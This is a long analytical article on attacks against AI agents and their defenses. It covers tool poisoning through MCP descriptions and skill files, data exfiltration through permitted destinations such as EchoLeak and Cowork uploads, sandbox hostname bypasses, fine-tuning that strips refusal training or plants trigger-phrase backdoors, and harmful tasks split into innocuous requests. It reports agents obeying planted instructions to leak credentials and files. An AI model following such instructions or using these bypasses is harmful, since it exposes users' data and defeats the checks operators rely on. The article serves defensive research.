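An attack that puts malicious text in a tool's description is called tool poisoning. It became a practical concern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to connect agents with outside tools. Within a year, developers published tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. When an agent connects to a server, the descriptions of its tools go straight into the model's context, before the user has asked for anything.

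A tool with a malicious description can cause harm without ever running. Suppose an attacker publishes a tool presented as a security checker, and its description says that the agent must read the user's private login key before handling any file. When the user later asks the agent to create a document, the agent follows this instruction and opens the key with the ordinary file tool, which has permission to read it. Restricting what the attacker's tool can do doesn't help, because the trusted file tool is the one that reads the key.

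*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases of this kind, built around 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers. Each test adds a poisoned tool to a server's tool list and gives the model a harmless request. The attack succeeds if the model calls a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

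The most effective attacks changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent take an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request called for the poisoned tool and 26.7% when it didn't.

Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute the low refusal rates to safety training that focuses on harmful content, whereas each call in these attacks is a normal use of a normal tool. Better reasoning didn't protect the models either. Turning on reasoning mode in the small model Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current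 ones, but malicious text can still enter a model's context by the same route.

Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. Almost none worked. Qwen3-8B followed 0.1% with reasoning and none without it. Their explanation is that a tool's output is the newest thing in the model's context and seems to call for a response, while a description is one entry in a long list. An instruction in a description needs to specify when it applies.

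The experiments by Sakib and colleagues don't fit that explanation well. When they removed the part of their text that says when it applies, the success rate of attacks through descriptions rose from 42.2% to 51.7%. They used different models and tasks, and they had chosen models already known to be vulnerable through descriptions, so both results may be correct for the models concerned. Together, the results suggest that an attack's success depends on the combination of wording and channel. A tester who moves one attack from outputs to descriptions and sees it fail therefore can't conclude that descriptions are safe from other attacks.

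### Skill files

Attackers can also use agent skills, a newer channel. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job such as editing slides. The agent always sees a short description of the skill and opens the full instructions when it decides they apply. Many users download skills written by strangers and rarely read them through.

Spotlighting and similar defenses assume that outside text is data and shouldn't contain instructions, but a skill file consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a line in a slide-editing skill that tells the agent to back up each document to a server. This is good practice if the company runs the server, but data theft if an attacker does.

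One study hid instructions in 23 skills and tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When an instruction could be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances, and the agent had no rule about it, agents carried it out in 41% to 79% of cases. Even plainly destructive instructions, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals, succeeded at rates ranging from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

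The position of the malicious text within the skill also mattered. In one comparison, Schmotz and colleagues told the agents that company policy forbade the action. Three models still carried it out 26.1% of the time on average when the instruction appeared only in the body of the file. Adding a sentence to the skill's short description raised this to 43.7%. Moving harmful code into a separate script also helped the attacker, often because the model ran the script without checking it.

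An open channel doesn't make every attack work. *SkillJect* (2026) reports that openly malicious instructions pasted into skill files succeeded in 0.0% of trials with four models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Automatically refined wording with the harmful part hidden did succeed.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) compares attacks through skill files and web pages on the same two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Handwritten attacks on web pages succeeded in none of 140 trials with multi-step tasks. Through skill files, the best attack succeeded in all 40 trials on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Of the three skill-file templates tried on Sonnet 4.6, the only one that worked was a long checklist with the harmful step buried in it. The other two failed in all 80 trials.

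Saban argues that developers have hardened their models mainly against attacks placed on web pages, which researchers test heavily. This is consistent with Anthropic's browser tests, where attack success fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. But Saban's comparison is much less controlled than the one by Sakib and colleagues. The malicious texts, tasks and scoring method all changed along with the channel, so we can't attribute the difference between 0% and 100% to the channel alone.

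Bhatti and Vaddina reanalyzed Saban's skill-file trials in *False Floors* (October 2026). In 1,342 trials without a defense, 50.5% of attacks succeeded, and the rate ranged from 26.3% to 94.2% across five models. The overall figure depends on the mix of trials, because not every model faced every template. All the attacks tried to steal data, and 91% of the trials came from a single domain. The model with the lowest rate also judged its own results, so it may have been safer than the others or just a more lenient judge.

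The trials also tested four defenses, including asking the user for confirmation and blocking network access. No attack succeeded in the 130 trials of each defense. But when Bhatti and Vaddina matched these with comparable undefended trials, only 10 could show whether a defense had made a difference, and the true attack success rate could still be as high as 31%. They found no sign in the logs that software had blocked any action. The agents may have read the stated policy and declined, in which case the defense still depended on the model's judgment of the text it read.

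## Data leaving AI assistants through permitted destinations

Planted instructions will sometimes fool a model, so developers also restrict what a fooled model can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains why the company thinks this is necessary. On a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Asking users to approve each action also proved unreliable, because Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests.

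To steal data, an attacker needs the model to read something private and then send it somewhere the attacker can see. Developers try to block the second step by running the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer and to the internet. A proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's outgoing traffic, checks each destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. If a planted instruction tells the model to send a file to the attacker's website, the connection fails. The allowlist guards a channel that leads out of the system, known in attack-surface theory as an exit point.

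### Uploads to someone else's account

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude's code tool access to the internet. The default setting, named "Package managers only" after the sites where programmers download software, limited the tool to a short list of approved domains. The first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to steal data through that entry. Anthropic's API can store files, and every request to it includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. Rehberger hid instructions and his own API key in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarize the document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it to a file and uploaded the file with Rehberger's key. The network controls allowed the upload because it went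 to a permitted destination, and they didn't check whose account received the file.

Rehberger had to work around Claude's refusals but not the allowlist. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then kept refusing, especially when the key appeared in plain text. He eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the request with harmless code, which was an adaptive attack on the model's training.

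*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes a failed attempt to use the same destination. The attack would have sent the stolen data to Claude as a chat message, using the attacker's key. But Anthropic doesn't show customers the messages sent with their keys, so the attacker couldn't have read the data. Another function of the same API did leak data, but a list of permitted domains can't block one function and allow the other.

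The replay test points to a coverage gap, because the allowlist restricted which servers the sandbox could reach but not which accounts were used on them. Luz found that the sandbox blocked connections to servers that weren't on the list, so sending the same file straight to the attacker's server would have failed.

### From the first report to a fix

Rehberger reported the problem on October 25, 2025, through HackerOne, a service companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the problem a model safety issue. On October 30, it told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

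The first classification had some basis, because the model had obeyed a stranger's instructions. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that this could happen, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But treating the problem as one of model behavior gave nobody a reason to change the network settings. Rehberger argued that the default settings themselves were vulnerable, and that users might wrongly assume "Package managers only" was secure. Anthropic comes close to his view in its 2026 account, saying that protection in the model will never be fully effective and that developers should design the containment first.

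In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an office-work agent that can read and edit files in a folder on the user's computer. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same kind of upload worked there. A user connected a folder of real estate documents and gave Cowork a skill file with invisible instructions. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The file included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

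PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the vulnerability Rehberger found but had not fixed it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

The fix that Anthropic later described uses a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry a session token, a temporary credential issued to that machine. If a planted instruction supplies the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

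The chat product took longer. In March 2026, Luz could still upload data from Claude.ai to an attacker's account. By then, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let Luz hide instructions in a link and was working on the rest. A later report, Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, also describes the upload as working, this time on a default installation of Claude Desktop. It mentions fixes for how an attacker gets instructions into the app, but none for the upload.

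Anthropic also stopped thinking of an allowlist as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function available there. In its account of the Cowork incident, Anthropic says that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", and later that the custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed. Both statements are reasonable, because the proxy met its specification, which covered destinations, but the product failed to keep the user's files private.

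A similar gap became public in June 2026. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) explains how an attacker could use the site's download counts to receive stolen data. Suppose the attacker publishes eight models, one for each bit of a letter. Planted instructions tell the agent to download files from some of them, and the attacker checks which counts went up to work out the letter. The agent uploads nothing and uses nobody else's key, so the account check added to Cowork wouldn't have helped. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw medium (6.0 out of 10), and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

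### Four protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from it by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, and the flaw became public in June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

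Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieves the attacker's email along with other material and follows the email's instructions. Copilot then puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. If anything requests that address, the attacker can read the data in the server's log. The attack had to defeat four protections to get that far, if the user's own caution counts as one.

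A classifier scanned incoming content for planted instructions, but it missed those in an email that the attacker had worded as an ordinary business request to a human reader. In this adaptive attack, the instructions arrived through a channel the classifier scanned and were the kind of text it was built to catch.

Copilot also had a filter to remove external links from its answers, which are formatted in a simple notation called Markdown. A Markdown link can put the address directly after the linked words or in a separate reference further down, and the filter recognized only the first form. Reddy and Gujral describe the filter's purpose as removing external links in general, which would make the omission an implementation bug. If Microsoft had specified only the first form, the failure would be a coverage gap, but it's hard to see why anyone would want such a filter.

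A link leaks data only if someone clicks on it, and a careful employee might not. EchoLeak avoided the need for a click by using an image, which the employee's browser loads as soon as the answer appears. Reddy and Gujral don't list the click among the bypassed controls, since Microsoft didn't build it as one. But any system that relies on users to avoid bad links has a coverage gap if images can send the same request without a click.

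To defend against malicious images, Microsoft used a content security policy that limited which domains the browser could load images from. The attacker's server wasn't one of them, so the browser blocked images that pointed directly to it. But the policy permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any web address it receives. The attacker had Copilot address the image to this service, with the attacker's own address inside the request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server. This was a coverage gap because the policy controlled where the browser connected but not where a permitted service connected next.

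EchoLeak therefore contained all three kinds of failure.

| Protection | Failure | What would repair it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier for planted instructions | Adaptive attack | A detector that withstands rewording |
| Removal of external links | Implementation bug | Code that recognizes both forms of link |
| The user's caution about links | Coverage gap | No automatic loading of images in answers |
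| List of permitted image sources | Coverage gap | No permitted service that forwards requests to other sites |

Repairing the link filter would have been the easiest way to stop this email, but an attacker who found another way to get an image into an answer could still have used the gap in the content security policy.

### The same gap a year later

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes such an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contains text for the search box, and Copilot follows that text as if the victim had typed it.

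In the planted text, the attacker tells Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because they sometimes contain one-time login codes. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such image into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the safeguard ran. If Microsoft meant to keep active content out of the browser altogether, this was an implementation bug.

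The content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, but it permitted all of Bing. Bing's image search fetches images from any address it is given, so it forwarded the data just as Teams had in EchoLeak. Whatever Microsoft did about Teams in 2025, its policies still permitted another service that could do the same. Taler recommends checking lists of permitted domains for any that fetch addresses supplied by users.

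According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although the standard scoring system gave it 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) described an even more direct route out of the consumer version of Copilot, which can fetch and summarize web pages. The attack put stolen data into a web address and had Copilot summarize the page there, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The attacker didn't need Teams or Bing to forward the data, because the feature could already contact outside websites. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026.

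### A correct list and a faulty filter

Claude Code's own allowlist proxy had an implementation bug at the same kind of boundary. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found that the proxy and the operating system could read the same hostname differently. An attacker could write a forbidden hostname, then a special character that some software treats as the end of the text, then a permitted hostname. The proxy checked the end of the whole string, found the permitted name and approved the connection. The operating system stopped reading at the special character and connected to the forbidden host.

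The threat model covered this attack, in which sandboxed code reached an unlisted host. Making the proxy parse hostnames the way the operating system does would be enough to stop it. No fix of that kind could have helped in Cowork, where the proxy had parsed the destination correctly.

The same sandbox had an earlier, simpler bug, CVE-2025-66479. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the software didn't properly enforce its network limits when the list of permitted domains was empty. A user who chose the strictest setting could therefore end up with no restriction. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025.

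A tester can find bugs like these by trying to reach forbidden hosts, although finding Guan's flaw also required an unusual hostname. Cowork's proxy would have passed every such test. To find the Cowork gap, the tester would have had to examine how an attacker could use a permitted host.

Guan says the hostname flaw remained until version 2.1.90 in April 2026, around the time of his report. But Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before the report. Guan also objected that Anthropic hadn't mentioned the flaw in its release notes. Users who had relied on the sandbox since October 2025 would have had no reason to check whether data had leaked.

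### The cost of closing the exits

Tying a destination to an account is a precise remedy, but each service needs its own version. Pluto Security examined Cowork's software and found that the proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's API. For connections to GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm, it checked only the domain name. GitHub also stores files for anyone with an account, so it could pose the same problem, although Pluto didn't report an attack through it. Rehberger, too, thought other domains on the code tool's default list might allow similar attacks.

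Extending the check to GitHub would mean decrypting that traffic too and deciding which accounts the user may legitimately write to. There may be several, for example if the user contributes to other people's projects. Even the check on Anthropic's API may block legitimate use, because the proxy accepts only the virtual machine's own token. It would presumably reject the user's own key, which the user might want Cowork to use when testing a program that calls Claude.

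Each new check also adds code that can fail. Anthropic reports that the widely used sandboxing software in its products held up, while the components it built itself had flaws. Stronger isolation also made Cowork harder to supervise, because the security software that many companies run on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

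A broader approach is to avoid giving an agent all the capabilities that data theft requires. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who fools an agent with all three can make it leak data. Removing any one should make that kind of theft impossible.

Removing private data works for an agent that only researches public websites, but it would leave an email assistant with little to do. Removing untrusted content is difficult because so much ordinary material comes from other people, including the emails an assistant has to read. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot keep outside emails separate from internal documents and the user's question, though they accept that this could make it ignore some relevant information.

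Users can also bring in untrusted content themselves. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but it included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. The instructions came from the user, so the defenses trained into the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped the theft.

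That leaves outside communication, which is often the easiest capability to give up. An agent that edits a folder of documents may not need the internet, and Claude Code's sandbox now blocks network access by default. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so the restriction also made the agent more convenient to use. But a coding agent often has to download software, so someone has to decide which connections are safe.

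An agent with a short allowlist can still communicate with the outside, as the Cowork and Hugging Face attacks did through permitted destinations. Before treating outside communication as removed, a developer would have to check whether an attacker could observe anything the agent does at each permitted destination, including anything the service forwards to other sites. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever a service adds a feature.

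## Refusal training undone by customer fine-tuning

Refusal training adjusts a chat model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, until the model declines harmful requests. Its threat model is an attacker who can type anything but can't change the weights. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a newer method, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. This method also depends on trained weights.

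A fine-tuning service lets customers change the weights. The customer uploads example prompts and answers, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result. The customer never sees the weights. If θ is the original weights and Δ is the change, the training looks for the Δ that minimizes

−Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δ)

where the sum runs over the customer's examples. This makes those answers as probable as possible. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, unless the customer's examples include refusals. The developer's safety tests measured refusals at θ, but the customer's users will talk to a model at θ + Δ.

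### Ten examples for under 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning could change a model's refusals. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, before and after tuning.

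| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The test requests didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models hadn't just memorized forbidden answers. A 2024 policy brief on the work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) suggests that the tuning broadly removed the guardrails and revealed behavior that was already there.

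The obedience examples contained no harmful text. They trained the model to adopt a completely obedient character and to carry out harmless requests.

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. One pass of fine-tuning on either collection weakened refusals in both models. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, but it matters more for the threat model because it requires no attacker, and a filter for harmful training data would find nothing to remove. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high school students. The company trusts the original model's safety record and doesn't notice that the tutor now answers questions the original would have refused.

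They suggest that fine-tuning may weaken refusals because the model forgets some of its earlier training as it learns new material, or because training it to be helpful works against its training to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make the training less stable, generally weakened refusals more.

### How much harm ordinary data does

Later work suggests that the effects of fine-tuning on ordinary data are less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before tuning. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers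 27.0% of the time before tuning, and the tuned version that did best on school math problems gave them 8.5% of the time.

Qi and colleagues took their main measurements for ordinary data after one training pass, around the point where the later study found the most harm. Customers would more likely use a version from a later pass, because accuracy on the task usually keeps rising. This suggests that measuring early can exaggerate the lasting damage, though it doesn't refute the 2023 figures because the two studies used different models.

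How safe a tuned model appears also depends on the test. After tuning on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Models tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model labeled many of those letters unsafe.

Some harmless data damages refusal training much more than other harmless data does. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse by mistake, paired with helpful answers, so each example taught the model to answer where it would have refused. The models then also complied more often with harmful requests, although the training data contained none.

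This happened only if the model had initially refused many of the training requests and couldn't use a superficial cue to tell them apart from other requests. In two versions of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the model initially refused 94% and 91% of the training requests. The first version had an obvious cue, and the tuned model complied with 5% of harmful requests. The second had no such cue, and the tuned model complied with 69%. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

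A customer could collect data like this with good intentions, for example to stop a model from refusing legitimate questions about medication, and a content filter would pass it. If the explanation is right, the harm would depend on whether the model learned a narrow rule about medication or became less inclined to refuse in general.

The same weakness exists in models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers selected recordings that resembled harmful content, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical customer would see.

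### Was it a coverage gap?

Qi and colleagues tried nearly the same attack through the prompt and through fine-tuning. When they put an instruction to be obedient in the original models' prompt, no answers received the top harmfulness score. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples with that instruction, 87.3% of its answers did. Refusal training held in the channel it was built for and failed when the attack came through the weights. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt included only the instruction and not the ten training examples.

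The service as a whole is harder to call a coverage gap, because OpenAI's threat model included harmful training data from launch. Its August 2023 launch announcement said it screened training data with its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4 "to preserve the default model's safety features".

That screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. They were exactly what the screen was meant to find, so this wasn't a coverage gap. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set the screen to flag data much less readily than its public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers. Their own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so a much better screen was already possible.

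The obedience examples were an adaptive attack on the screening because they were written specifically to get past moderation. None of the tools tried, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged them.

The screen was supposed to detect unsafe data, so it was not meant to stop the Alpaca and Dolly collections. Even if it had worked perfectly, the tuned model would still have lost some of the safety features that OpenAI wanted to preserve.

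| Training data | Failure of refusal training | Failure of the 2023 screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful examples | Coverage gap | Missed what it was meant to catch |
| Obedience examples | Coverage gap | Adaptive attack |
| Ordinary, harmless data | Coverage gap | Coverage gap |

### Screening the data and testing the model

Testing the tuned model is the remedy for the last of these gaps, because it can reveal weakened refusals whatever caused them. When Microsoft opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning, it checked both the training data and the resulting model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service scans the data before training and rejects the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful.

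OpenAI's current guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a similar test in 13 categories, each with its own threshold. If a model fails, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. The guide also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

These tests can also have gaps. Microsoft lists four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. But in the 2023 experiments, ordinary data weakened refusals most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A model could refuse fewer requests for help with fraud and still pass a test limited to those four categories. OpenAI's list includes advice on illegal acts, which should cover at least some of the harms missing from Microsoft's.

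Customers have complained about false alarms. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the service rejected a file in which the public moderation tool had flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer reports that a model failed the safety tests after training on data that had previously produced a passing model, and a reply says OpenAI released an update to fix the problem. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest the screening had become stricter than in 2023.

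Attackers then adapted by designing training data to pass the checks, so the problem was no longer just a coverage gap. Some kept the share of harmful examples very small, since services usually reject a dataset only when it contains too much flagged content. Others wrote harmful examples in a code that the model learned during training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this approach got past four layers of defense on GPT-4, including data screening and a test of the tuned model.

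Fine-tuning can also add harmful behavior that is hard to detect. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of requests with the phrase but only 4.2% of requests without it. To a provider that doesn't know the phrase, the model would look almost as safe as the original.

A filter that judges each sample alone, however good, can't catch an attack whose harmful information lies in the pattern across samples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, built such attacks entirely from samples that looked harmless, both in training and in later use. The attacks worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded a stronger monitor that had caught other fine-tuning attacks.

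Fine-tuning services also leak information through the training loss they report to customers, which measures how well the model fits the customer's examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes research that used these loss values to develop prompt injections against closed models. Neither filtering the training data nor testing the tuned model's refusals would address this leak.

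### How well auditors detect attacks

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after tuning. The agent could look for patterns in the data, form a theory about the attack and test it on the tuned model. They evaluated the agent on eight attacks that basic content moderation misses and five harmless tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each.

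With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. It detected 19.4% with only a standard set of harmful requests, the tool most like the providers' own tests of tuned models, and 23.1% when it could only read the training data. The agent did better with both because it could use clues in the data to decide what to ask the model. It also learned some of the secret codes from the examples.

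The 1% false alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. A 1% rate would also be a burden when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and flag 999 legitimate jobs, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack.

Some of those false alarms might deserve attention, though. Egler and colleagues counted a job as harmless if its data was harmless, and Alpaca was one of the five. When the agent noticed that such a job had weakened the model's refusals, they counted its correct warning as a false alarm. A provider that wants every tuned model to stay safe needs a different definition of a false alarm from one that wants to catch attackers.

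Many research defenses also assume there is harmful data to find. *Antibody* (2026) and *Surgery* (2026) model the customer's dataset as a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, and try to limit the influence of the harmful ones. A dataset with no harmful examples, like Alpaca, falls outside that threat model. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful tuning in the model's internal activity rather than its answers. That could help with hidden triggers, but its stated target is still contaminated training data.

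### Models that anyone can tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it shut out organizations that had never used the platform, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining active customers. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models (January 14, 2027, for GPT-4.1). OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice. The software company Tessl wrote in 2026 that Google and Anthropic still offered fine-tuning through cloud services.

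Customers can also download an open-weight model and tune it themselves. No provider can then screen the data or test the result, so any protection has to be built into the weights and survive the tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Under the most effective of these attacks against it, each model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

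The added defenses tend to assume a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defenses on four models by letting the attacker train for longer. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, which suggests that the defenses mostly delay the loss of refusals. Once the developer has released the weights, the attacker decides how long to train, so a defense that holds for a few hundred steps may not hold for a few thousand.

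## Harmful tasks split into requests that look harmless

A defense that covers the right channel can still miss an attack if it inspects each request separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to draft tender documents, request price quotes and look up suppliers. These are ordinary purchasing tasks, but together they were meant to evade trade controls by bringing European-made goods with possible military uses to Russia through other countries. Anthropic says such cases are hard to catch because the requests "seem individually mundane".

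The unit of inspection is how much material a defense judges together. The smallest common unit is a single message. Larger units are an exchange (a message and the model's answer), a conversation (a series of exchanges), an account (all of one customer's conversations), and a provider's traffic across all its customers.

Like the fine-tuning attacks built from harmless-looking samples, a harmful task split across several requests can get past a filter that judges each request correctly. Suppose a task has four parts, and ordinary users often ask about each part for harmless reasons. The filter should allow all four requests, and the harm comes from one person having all four answers.

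*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 91 harmful tasks for testing defenses. It includes a task only if models refuse it as a single request but should allow each part on its own. A defense can therefore be tested by sending it the whole task in one message and then the same task in parts. If it stops only the first, the coverage gap comes from inspecting each request separately.

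### Judging prompts and answers together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that check Claude's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Some prompts broke a harmful request into fragments, and the request became recognizable only when the model began to answer. There were also answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

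Their replacement, the exchange classifier, checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt and the conversation so far. It took 50% more compute to run, so they divided the work into two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing. The probe takes almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

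| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws per 100,000 attacks | Real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons. The rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 flaws, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. The compute savings are more certain, and they show that inspecting larger units doesn't have to take much compute. The refusal rate is also far below the first published version's 0.38%. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

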